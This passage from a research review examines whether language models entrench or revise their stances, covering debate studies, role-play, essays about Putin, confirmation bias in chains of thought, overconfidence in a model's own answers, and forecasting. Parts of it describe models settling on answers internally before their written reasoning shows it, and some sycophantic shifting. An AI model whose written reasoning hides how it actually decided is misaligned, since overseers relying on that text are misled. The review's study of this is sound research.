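|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.67 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.29 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Mistral | −0.30 | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |

All four models moved more when the argument opposed their average leaning than when it supported it. This is the reverse of biased assimilation in people. The limits of the scale may account for part of the difference, because a rating of −2 cannot fall further. Kaur calls the movement sycophantic, but the prompt did not attribute the argument to the user, so the models may have responded to the text itself rather than to anyone's wish for agreement.

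Ratings hardly moved on some statements, including "No one can feel naturally homosexual" and a claim that one's own race is superior. Kaur attributes this kind of rigidity to safety training. Ratings moved easily on whether charity is better than social security and whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation.

### Debates with a model's own copies

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) has the best measurements of noise. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a statement, and a third copy rated the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. The statements came from the Political Compass test, with added items on misinformation and some nonsense claims, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. In "biased" debates, the copy defending the model's first view was told to argue badly.

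The models date from 2024 or earlier. The first column below gives the standard deviation of a model's ratings over twenty attempts at the same question, and the others give the average size of the change.

| Model | Variation on repeating | Rewording | Fair debate | Biased debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 0.09 | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
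| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The two Llama models gave nearly the same rating every time until they read a debate, so repeatability is a poor guide to how well a stance will survive an argument. The smaller one changed its rating by almost half the scale whether its side argued well or badly, which suggests that the arguments themselves hardly mattered. Mistral Large changed its rating much more when its side argued badly than when it argued well. Qwen2 72B's ratings changed less after debates than they varied by chance.

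Rennard and colleagues also found that fair debates often reinforced a model's first view when it was moderate, but sometimes weakened strong views. M could miss this mixed pattern.

They take a small shift as a sign of strong bias. This seems doubtful for nonsense and misinformation, where a model should keep its view. In their human comparison, twenty people held firm on religion, race and the economy but moved fairly easily on nonsense and misinformation. None changed their rating on abortion rights by even one point.

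No model is steady in every study. GPT-5 had the highest rate of change in Geng and colleagues' debates but kept its stance on 15 of Alali and colleagues' 24 issues. Grok-3-mini was the steadiest under short prompts, while its successor, Grok 4, changed the most answers after reading. The length of the opposing argument and the questions chosen seem to matter at least as much as the model.

### Stronger commitment in role-play

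Role-play can make a model commit more strongly to a stance without changing its political leaning. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models, including some from 2026 such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on twenty role-play stories about issues such as the minimum wage and surveillance cameras. Each story had four stages, and three judge models scored every reply for political leaning and commitment to a stance.

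Commitment averaged 3.08 out of 5 when the models answered a direct political question and 4.47 during the stories. Political leaning, on a scale from −100 to 100, changed by an average of only 0.61 points between the first and last stages. Grok 4.1 changed the most, by 8.44 points.

Commitment peaked at 4.75 in the third stage, where the model faces a deadline and must say what is non-negotiable. The stories therefore require what looks like hardening. A researcher could test whether the model's earlier replies also contribute by giving it the third stage without them.

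Another difficulty, which Khetan and Khetan acknowledge, is that they can't fully separate the values a model tends to express from those of the character it plays. Some models invented personal details for their characters, and GPT and Grok sometimes adopted religious personalities. A firmer stance may therefore come from the character and disappear when the model stops playing it.

### Essays about Putin

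A model's own writing can also move it away from its usual answer. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a short essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution in statistics. They then asked it to rate Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia, telling it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, the average rating was 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after favourable essays, 1.03 below it after unfavourable ones, and almost exactly at the mean after control essays. Lehr and colleagues stress that these effects are much larger than those in comparable human experiments. But they divide each difference by the spread of the ratings, and repeated answers from one model may vary less than answers from many people, so the comparison may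 exaggerate how far GPT-4o moved.

The design comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. People who argue against their own view often move towards what they wrote, mainly when they believe they chose to write it. A second study, with 900 essays, therefore varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In one version, it was told to write a particular essay. In the other, it was told that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

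Compared with the matching control group, a favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations without choice and 1.24 with it. An unfavourable essay lowered it by 0.81 without choice and 1.09 with it. Claude 3.5 scored the essays for quality and tone, and controlling for those scores barely reduced the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a human self, but they leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

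About three-quarters of the shift appeared even without any choice, which is unusual in human experiments. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a "context window effect", in which a favourable essay makes favourable words more likely to follow, but they argue that this effect should not depend on choice.

A commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, disputes this argument, pointing out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme and unintuitive effects on a model's answers even if the model has nothing like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny attributing sentience to GPT-4o and offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' claim about the evidence.

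The critics' general point seems right to me. "You can freely choose" and "write this essay" are different prompts, and GPT-4o could have learned from human writing that people stand by what they chose to write. It would then show the effect of choice without having any drive for consistency. Either way, users get a rating that depends on which essay they requested first, when it should rest on broad knowledge.

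### Does it matter who wrote the text?

These results might be reconciled with the earlier ones by the hypothesis that models hold their views more firmly after writing text themselves but shift in response to text from others. This fits the ChangeMyView scores, where the model wrote all the reasoning, and Kaur's finding that stances moved after models were given arguments. It also fits the rise in commitment during role-play, if the models' earlier replies helped to cause it.

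The Putin essays only partly fit the idea that models entrench their first views. GPT-4o's rating moved towards what it had written, but the researchers had chosen which side it argued. The essays therefore moved the rating away from its usual answer as readily as towards it. Moving towards its own text entrenches a model's first view only when the text argues for that view.

Geng and colleagues' debates count against the hypothesis. GPT-5 wrote arguments for its own view while debating an opponent, yet it switched sides in more than half of the cases. If writing those arguments had hardened its view, the opponent's arguments should have had less effect. The hypothesis also gets no support from Alali and colleagues' study, where supplied arguments changed only 21% of stances, or from the debates that did not change Qwen2 72B's position.

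Kaur's data allow a more direct comparison. In some runs, the model received the argument with the question. In others, it first gave a rating and a reason, then received the argument with its own reply still in context. Averaged over the four models, arguments against a statement shifted ratings by 0.72 points when they came with the question and by 1.22 points when they came after the model's reply. Arguments in favour shifted ratings by about 0.8 points in both cases. If models entrenched their first views, the shifts should have been smaller after a reply. However, the comparison is confounded, because a user who raises an argument after the model has answered may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

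A simpler hypothesis is that answers move towards whichever side the preceding text mainly supports, regardless of who wrote it. A chain of thought that defends an initial leaning would then entrench it, while a supplied counterargument or an essay for the other side would pull the answer away. This fits more of the results than the first hypothesis, including the half of the Putin result that the first did not fit.

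This account still leaves some results unexplained. Under it, two-sided debates should have little effect, but GPT-5 often changed its stance after one. Some stances also don't change in response to any kind of text, probably because training has fixed them firmly. The effect of choice in the Putin study suggests that how a text came about matters somewhat, as well as what it argues.

Separating the two accounts would require testing the same essay in different roles. A model could write an essay about banning cars from a city centre, and fresh copies of the model could receive it as either a user's opinion or an anonymous document. Half the essays should support the model's first answer and half should oppose it. If authorship matters, an essay will affect the model that wrote it differently from the copies that only read it. Experiments on how far models trust their own answers make part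 of this comparison.

### What can count as a fault without an answer key

Alali and colleagues note that there is no straightforward way to fact-check a normative claim. No outcome will show whether the city should have allowed the street performance, so neither calibration nor the Brier score applies. A model's stance may change because its first answer neglected a consideration, or hold because that answer already took everything into account.

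Some of the 24 issues are partly factual. Whether demands for democracy set off the Arab Spring is mainly a question for historians, and an argument about it can supply evidence. GPT-5 reversed its answer to this question after a brief counterargument. Its training data probably included the relevant facts, so at least one of its two answers made poor use of them.

Even when no one can say which answer is right, a reasoner's stance should not depend on irrelevant features such as the order of the arguments. People's conclusions often do depend on order, as they did when the early chips in Nickerson's urn example outweighed the later ones. In the prompts that Rennard and colleagues published, the side that agrees with the statement always speaks last. Some of the shifts they measured could therefore reflect a preference for the last speaker, which they could check by running each debate in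 both orders.

A model's stance should not depend on wording either, provided that both versions ask the same thing. "Was Russia justified?" and "Was Russia unjustified?" should get opposite answers. But Alali and colleagues also pair "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about Israelis. A person can consistently say yes to both, so a changed score on that pair may not indicate a fault.

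A model can sometimes have good reason to consider who is speaking. A doctor's opinion of a drug, for example, is evidence about the drug. It is much harder to justify changing a stance on the Aegean islands depending on whether the question is in Greek or Turkish, since the language doesn't affect the islands' legal status.

The Putin study shows why these checks are needed in addition to the martingale property. Suppose a coin toss decides whether GPT-4o writes a favourable or an unfavourable essay about Putin. The toss carries no information about him, so its result should not affect GPT-4o's rating, but it does. The average update doesn't reveal this fault. In the first study, the average of the ratings after the two kinds of essay was almost identical to the control rating, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the change before the toss.

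## What happens inside a chain of thought

If answers move towards whichever side the preceding text supports, a chain of thought will entrench a view whenever the model mostly writes points that support that view. Under the proposed mechanism, the model already favours one answer before it writes anything, and this affects which points it writes down. Those points then become part of the text from which it computes its answer, and they support the side it already favoured. In the metro case, a model that starts at 60% writes about finished tunnels and hired drivers, and this list raises its estimate to 75%.

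Any link in this chain could be missing. A model might lean one way and still list points fairly, or list one-sided points and then discount them. Most experiments test only one link.

### From question to reasoning to answer

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the mechanism as a product of two probabilities:

P(R, A | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

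Q is the question, B the model's initial belief, R the reasoning and A the answer. B appears in both factors because an initial belief could distort the reasoning the model writes and how it uses that reasoning.

They estimated B by asking the model for an answer without any reasoning and recording the probability of each option. B is strong if nearly all the probability is on one option and weak if it is spread about evenly. Four other models, most of them much larger, read each piece of reasoning and judged which answer it supported, and the majority verdict was used. The models under study were Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, all small and from 2023 or 2024.

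The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. When the model's initial belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, with more about the answer it ended up supporting and fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer the model had given without reasoning. Wan and colleagues measured eight features, six of which correlated strongly with belief strength. However, they calculated these correlations from averages over groups of questions with similar belief strength, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. Belief strength may therefore predict the reasoning on any single question much less well.

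Initial beliefs also affected how the model used its reasoning. When the model's initial belief was weak, its answer depended heavily on whether the reasoning was relevant and reached an explicit conclusion, but these qualities mattered less when the belief was strong.

Wan and colleagues then had one model answer questions after giving it another model's reasoning. They chose questions where the reasoning contradicted the answering model's direct answer but was enough by itself to settle the question. SocialIQA, their other source for this test, asks about social situations.

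| Reasoning written by | Answer given by | Questions | Followed the reasoning, strong belief (%) | Medium belief (%) | Weak belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | SocialIQA | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | SocialIQA | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

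In every row of the table, models with stronger beliefs followed the reasoning less often. But a rational reasoner would show the same pattern. Suppose a piece of reasoning is four times as likely to appear if the answer it supports is right. By Bayes' rule, seeing that reasoning should raise a 40% belief in the answer to 73%, enough to change the reasoner's choice, but a 5% belief to only 17%. The table shows how often models followed the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was right, so it cannot show that strong beliefs had too much influence.

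The same objection applies to Mistral-7B's tendency to confirm its direct answers, since a well-calibrated model that is 95% sure should rarely change its answer. The best evidence of a fault comes from questions it confidently got wrong. Reasoning seldom corrected these answers, and most of the errors arose in writing the reasoning rather than in drawing an answer from it. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but a model that lacked the relevant fact would also write bad reasoning and stay wrong.

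### The tasks thought to be most exposed

Wan and colleagues rank their tasks by vulnerability to confirmation bias. They base the ranking on how subjective each task is and how much unstated knowledge it requires, without measuring the bias. CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA are ranked most vulnerable, followed by PIQA (everyday physics) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts). Next is a version of StrategyQA that supplies the facts, and last is AQuA (algebra problems). If the bias limits what reasoning can achieve, reasoning should help least on the tasks ranked most vulnerable.

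| Change in accuracy with reasoning (percentage points) | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −2.1 | +3.7 | +14.3 |
| SocialIQA | +0.2 | +6.7 | +10.1 |
| PIQA | −0.8 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| StrategyQA | +3.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| StrategyQA with facts supplied | +7.4 | +5.7 | +2.6 |
| AQuA | +12.6 | +18.9 | +28.4 |

Wan and colleagues write that Mistral-7B's gains strictly follow the ranking, and they nearly do, though SocialIQA and PIQA are out of order by one point. But OLMo2-7B's gains on the five tasks other than algebra run in exactly the reverse order. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the weaker initial beliefs of OLMo2-7B and Llama3-8B, which leave less for reasoning to overcome. They may be right, but the ranking alone predicts the results of only one of the three models.

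If bias enters when a model chooses which facts to recall, supplying the facts should increase the gain from reasoning. On StrategyQA, supplying them raised that gain by 3.9 points for Mistral-7B, but this is a difference of nine answers out of 229, and OLMo2-7B's gain fell slightly.

All three models show large gains on algebra. These gains can be explained without a theory of bias, because written steps let a model do calculations that it can't do in a single step. The ranking resembles the contrast that He and colleagues found between forecasts and opinions, but the evidence here is too weak to explain that contrast.

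### Trust in one's own answers

A model might also give text extra weight because it appears to be the model's own. The proposed test for this, in which the same text appears in different roles, closely resembles experiments with short factual answers.

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's own turn. The average gap was 15.8 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave the word "true", 18.1 when the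 model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 for the larger Qwen model. It also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without the answer options, though it was usually smaller. In a check on GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, the differences on MMLU were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods.

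Since each question has one correct option, confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, just as the bets of two debaters should. The total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared in the model's own turn, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's turn. So the models overrated the user's answers too, but by less. Sycophancy would have made them more confident in the user's answers than in their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence.

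The researchers put every option into the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen, so the extra confidence can't come from any reasons the model had for choosing an answer. Placing an answer in the model's turn was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. This suggests that entrenchment could happen without any selective use of evidence. However, all these questions have correct answers, and nobody has shown that the same happens with opinions.

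*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing its first answer makes a model keep it. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second turn, it received advice said to come from another model with a stated accuracy, then chose again. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half the runs, the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

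Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. This difference partly reflects chance. When a model finds two options about equally likely, it will often pick the other one the second time if it can't see its first choice, but it can simply keep a choice it can see. The changes in confidence are better evidence. Blank advice gives a rational reasoner no reason to change its probability. Gemma's confidence in its first choice matched that standard almost exactly when the choice was hidden, but was 21 points too high on average when it was visible. The model wrote no reasoning in this experiment, so seeing its first answer was enough to strengthen its view.

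Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared: Gemma changed 33.2% of answers when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden. To check whether Gemma was just copying, they also replaced its answer with the wrong one on a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. This rules out blind copying, but a weaker tendency to copy could still matter for questions on which the model is unsure.

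The same experiment contains strong evidence against a general reluctance to change. When the first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time, and its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted. Advice that agreed moved it only about 1.1 times as far. When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed that answer only 39.2% of the time after disagreement, but it still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, after adjusting for the boost from seeing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues report no confirmation bias under these conditions, because the model did not favour evidence on its own side. When the first answer was visible, though, Gemma's confidence was usually too near 100% to show whether it gave agreeing advice extra weight.

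In Kaur's study, opposing arguments had more effect after a model had given its own rating, but that comparison added both a visible reply and a critical follow-up message. Kumaran and colleagues kept the second message in both conditions and varied only whether the model's first answer was present. Their results show that the answer itself made the model harder to persuade.

### How early the answer settles

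If a model's early lean decides its final answer, that answer should be predictable long before the reasoning ends. Researchers can check this by cutting the reasoning off partway and making the model answer at once. They have used such forced answers for some years to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write, as in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). A model that gives the same answer with and without its reasoning may not have needed the reasoning to choose it.

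In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two reasoning models from 2025. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the text revealed the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started out much less accurate and improved together. For R1, the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. In tests on MMLU with smaller versions of R1, larger models settled on an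 answer earlier, probably because they already knew more of the answers.

A model can settle on an answer early without being biased. If it can already recall a country's capital, for example, reasoning won't improve its answer. The result for hard questions is evidence against the idea that chains of thought generally justify a choice the model has already made.

However, on easy questions models settle on an answer internally before their text shows it, which adds to the doubts about He and colleagues' judge model, since it sees only the text. Some of what it rates as entrenchment may be a model slowly disclosing an answer it has already settled on, although models could behave differently on forecasts and opinions than on MMLU questions.

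*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems, forcing an answer after every sentence of reasoning to find where the answer settled. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence instead of rising gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the remaining text hedged or rechecked the answer but had little effect on it.

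The models often held a different answer with some confidence before giving it up, so a preference formed midway through a chain does not always strengthen itself. Chains that included such a guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. However, Scalena and colleagues analysed only cases in which the model was wrong without reasoning and much more confident of the correct answer with it. This excludes questions on which the model kept its first answer, including those on which reasoning entrenched an error.

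Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers before the settling point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for changes after it. When half the numbers were changed, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs. They describe the later reasoning as having little to no impact. That seems too strong, because changing half the numbers in it altered the answer in 28% of runs, even though all the earlier, correct reasoning was still in the model's context.

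A probe can also find information that the model isn't yet using to answer, so reading an answer early doesn't show that the model is committed to it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read the carried digits in arithmetic problems at several points in the text, but the answer the model would have given kept changing and usually became reliably correct only near the end. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a model can commit to a wrong answer as well as a right one, so the stability of an answer doesn't show whether it is correct.

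None of these studies tests how changing the model's initial lean affects the arguments it writes. Researchers could test this by inserting a randomly chosen first answer into the model's turn and comparing the arguments that follow. If the model mostly argued for whichever answer it was given, that would establish the link between lean and reasoning that Wan and colleagues could only infer from correlations.

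### Answering the same question repeatedly

Asking a model the same question repeatedly isolates the effect of its own earlier answers from the effect of arguments. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Llama-3.1-8B answered the same CommonsenseQA question many times, with each answer conditioned on the previous ones. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Falck and colleagues had earlier found violations of the martingale property, which requires these averages to stay constant, in synthetic tasks such as coin tosses. The newer study suggests that the violation is mostly temporary for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

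The researchers measured how far the probabilities moved but not whether they moved towards the first answer, so the drift may not be entrenchment. On CommonsenseQA, using the overall frequencies of the repeated answers gave an accuracy of 50.0%, compared with 78.0% for asking once in the usual way. The instruction to list answers may have caused part of this loss. When the researchers first supplied five answers that the model had given independently, the drift shrank and accuracy returned to 78.0%. They also trained models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which reduced the drift further but did not improve calibration in every test.

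Self-reinforcement is possible even when the average stays perfectly stable. For example, an urn starts with six "yes" balls and four "no" balls. Each time someone draws a ball, they return it and add another of the same kind. The chance of drawing "yes" next rises from 60% to 64% after a "yes" and falls to 55% after a "no", but the average is still 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 60%. The process satisfies the martingale property exactly, even though early draws have a lasting influence and each urn drifts towards its own proportion of "yes" balls. A model that copied its earlier answers in this way would pass the test even though it would gain no information from them.

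### Reasoning that corrects overconfidence

The strongest evidence against the mechanism comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models from 2025 with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models answered two sets of trivia questions and four sets of harder academic questions, reasoning step by step and then stating their confidence. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

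Higher accuracy does not fully explain this. On NonambigQA, one of the trivia sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its non-reasoning counterpart (57.0% vs. 64.0%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller (20.9 points vs. 24.6).

Yoon and colleagues then cut off the reasoning at ten-per-cent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their reasoning went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning and worse at the end. This difference is relevant to He and colleagues' study because five of its six models were ordinary models reasoning step by step.

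To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They then returned the edited text to the model and asked again for its answer and confidence.

| Reasoning supplied | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | TriviaQA calibration gap | NonambigQA accuracy (%) | NonambigQA calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 4.2 | 49.1 | 19.5 |
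| Without hedging phrases | 72.6 | 10.9 | 50.0 | 26.2 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1 | 16.1 | 50.0 | 34.1 |
| None | 69.7 | 15.0 | 45.7 | 35.9 |

Removing the model's explicit assessment of its own confidence from the chain of thought made little difference. Taking out the alternatives and the backtracking barely changed accuracy but made calibration about as poor as with no reasoning.

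This experiment supports both sides of the argument. The researchers edited balanced reasoning to keep only the passages that supported the final answer, and calibration got worse, presumably through overconfidence. This is what the last step of the proposed mechanism predicts, and the evidence comes from changing the text directly rather than from correlations. However, the edited text was also shorter, which could account for some of the effect. The original reasoning also shows that a model need not write one-sidedly in the first place. On NonambigQA, if the calibration gaps reflect overconfidence throughout, average confidence fell from about 82% without reasoning to 69% with it, which is the reverse of entrenchment.

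Ordinary models also improved when their prompt included three examples of reasoning with alternatives and backtracking. GLM-4's calibration gap on NonambigQA fell from 33.8 points to 12.6. The benefit seems to come from how a model reasons, and reinforcement learning is one way to teach this kind of reasoning. This could be why DeepSeek R1 had a lower Martingale Score than the other models on opinion questions, and why Qwen3-32B showed less confirmation bias in *DERELAB* with its thinking mode on.

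These findings appear to conflict with Scalena and colleagues' finding that rechecking rarely changes an answer, but confidence can change while the answer stays the same. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a model names Cleisthenes throughout, but its stated confidence falls when it considers Pericles and rises when it rejects him. Scalena and colleagues measured next-word probabilities, which can miss doubt expressed in the text. Boppana and colleagues' results partly support taking such doubt seriously. They found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal belief shifted substantially, though not consistently at the same moment as the shift.

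The kind of question probably also matters. On a trivia question, considering a rival answer can bring up a relevant fact, such as when Pericles lived. On a moral question, a model can list rival considerations and still have no fact that determines how much weight to give them. Yoon and colleagues tested only questions with correct answers, so the improvement may not extend to opinions. The reasoning models were still overconfident on the harder trivia set and seldom stated a confidence below 55%.

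More reasoning does not always help. When Yoon and colleagues added the word "Wait" to the end of reasoning models' reasoning to make them continue, calibration did not reliably improve. By then a model may already have considered all the alternatives it is going to find, so further text would only repeat them.

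## When new evidence arrives from outside

A news report or laboratory result can give a model information it could not have worked out by reasoning. This evidence may support either side, whereas a model reasoning alone may list points for only one side. If entrenchment comes mainly from these one-sided lists, it should weaken when evidence comes from outside. The results so far mostly fit this prediction, but they conflict on whether models give new evidence too much or too little weight.

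### Revising a forecast after the news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares how models and human forecasters revise their forecasts. The researchers took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts, and found times when forecasters had posted comments. For each comment, they searched for news from the preceding week and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment, which gave 1,613 pairs of question and article. A model forecast each event once without the article and once with it, and the researchers compared the change in its forecast with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period.

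The six models were small. Three were reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, and three were ordinary models from the same families. When they stated their confidence on a ten-point scale, the reasoning models agreed with the crowd about whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in 25–35% of cases, and the ordinary models in 22–26%. Random guessing among the three options would agree a third of the time, although Yuan and colleagues write that models often get the direction right. The models did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast. Agreement for the largest reasoning model rose from 34% to 49%, so it could partly identify the direction the news implied but did not turn this into a suitable confidence rating.

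Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the revisions are systematically too small. The larger models tended to answer "still" when asked for a direction, but the published error figures don't establish that conclusion. They average the squared differences between the model's change and the crowd's, so a change that is too large counts the same as one that is too small. The ten-point scale also hides small revisions, because a model that would move from 60% to 63% has to answer 6 both times. The researchers put the crowd's forecasts through a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but converts 100% to 73%, so a model that copied the crowd exactly would not get a perfect score.

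The two forecasts came from separate runs, so a model could not see its earlier answer when it read the news. Even if the revisions were too small, this would therefore not show that the models were defending a first answer. Lack of information doesn't seem to be the whole problem either. When the two larger reasoning models received every news item up to the later date instead of just the latest, their agreement with the crowd fell by about 3 points.

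### A forecaster that keeps a written belief

Murphy (2026) tested a much stronger system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. It has up to ten steps to search the web or look up data. At each step, the model writes a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. It then decides what to look up next. The system is Bayesian only in a loose sense, because the model writes each new probability itself instead of calculating it by Bayes' rule.

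Murphy used 400 questions from ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting by AI systems. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half asked about statistical series, such as whether a share price would rise. The forecast dates were in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and filters removed most news published after those dates from the search results. ForecastBench scores forecasts with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

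With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 73.3, compared with 70.8 for Cassi, a rival forecasting system. Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 on the half of the questions it had attempted, and the difference was not statistically significant. A baseline without a language model scored 69.9 by repeating the market price or, for statistical series, the historical frequency. Most of the system's advantage over this baseline came from the statistical series. On market questions, it was only 2.3 points ahead, not a significant difference, although it had the market price and could search for news.

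Murphy tested whether the written record helped by running the same search system without it. The scores below are for market questions, where the market price alone scored 81.5.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

Without the record, all three models scored lower than they would have by repeating the price they had been shown. This suggests that they gave too much weight to their search results, though Murphy does not test the difference for significance. The record helped both Gemini models and made no clear difference to GPT-5.4. It also made the Gemini models' market forecasts more consistent across runs, cutting the standard deviation from about 10 points to 3. One possible explanation is that rewriting a probability at each step keeps the forecast near the market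 price, which would be a useful kind of anchoring. Murphy does not know why the record helped and suggests that it may also have led to better searches.

In one published run, the system forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50%, dropped to 5% after its first search, and rose to 65% after finding that the president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. It stayed there through several more searches, then submitted 28%. The squares of these changes add up to about 0.70, whereas a rational reasoner who starts at 50% would average at most 0.25. A single run can exceed that average by chance, and Murphy chose this one as an example, so it does not show that the system generally overreacts.

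The last drop, of 37 points, came without a new search, when the model combined two earlier findings that suggested the site used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear in time, so here reasoning about the available evidence corrected the forecast instead of amplifying it. The other four runs did not make this inference, and the five forecasts averaged 57%.

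Murphy also tried calculating the updates. Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and the ratio of the two ratings determined the update. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the written belief and 63.1 for the prior alone. The method worked best when Murphy cut the updates to about a third of their calculated size. A likely reason is that search results often repeat one another, and without the cut, the method counts each repetition as new evidence.

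### Laboratory experiments with five newer models

Akke and colleagues measured updating at each step of a search for the best combination of ingredients. Their seven datasets cover proteins, chemical reactions, peptides, solar-cell materials and catalysts. They tested five models from 2025 and 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed three to ten experiments, and the researchers looked up the results and added them to its prompt.

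They varied how much the models could use their prior knowledge. One version of the prompt named the chemicals, a second gave most of them generic labels but kept their chemical properties, and a third disguised the task as a choice among things such as cars and animals. The data were the same in every version. If the models entrenched their prior knowledge, the effect should have been strongest when they could recognize the chemistry.

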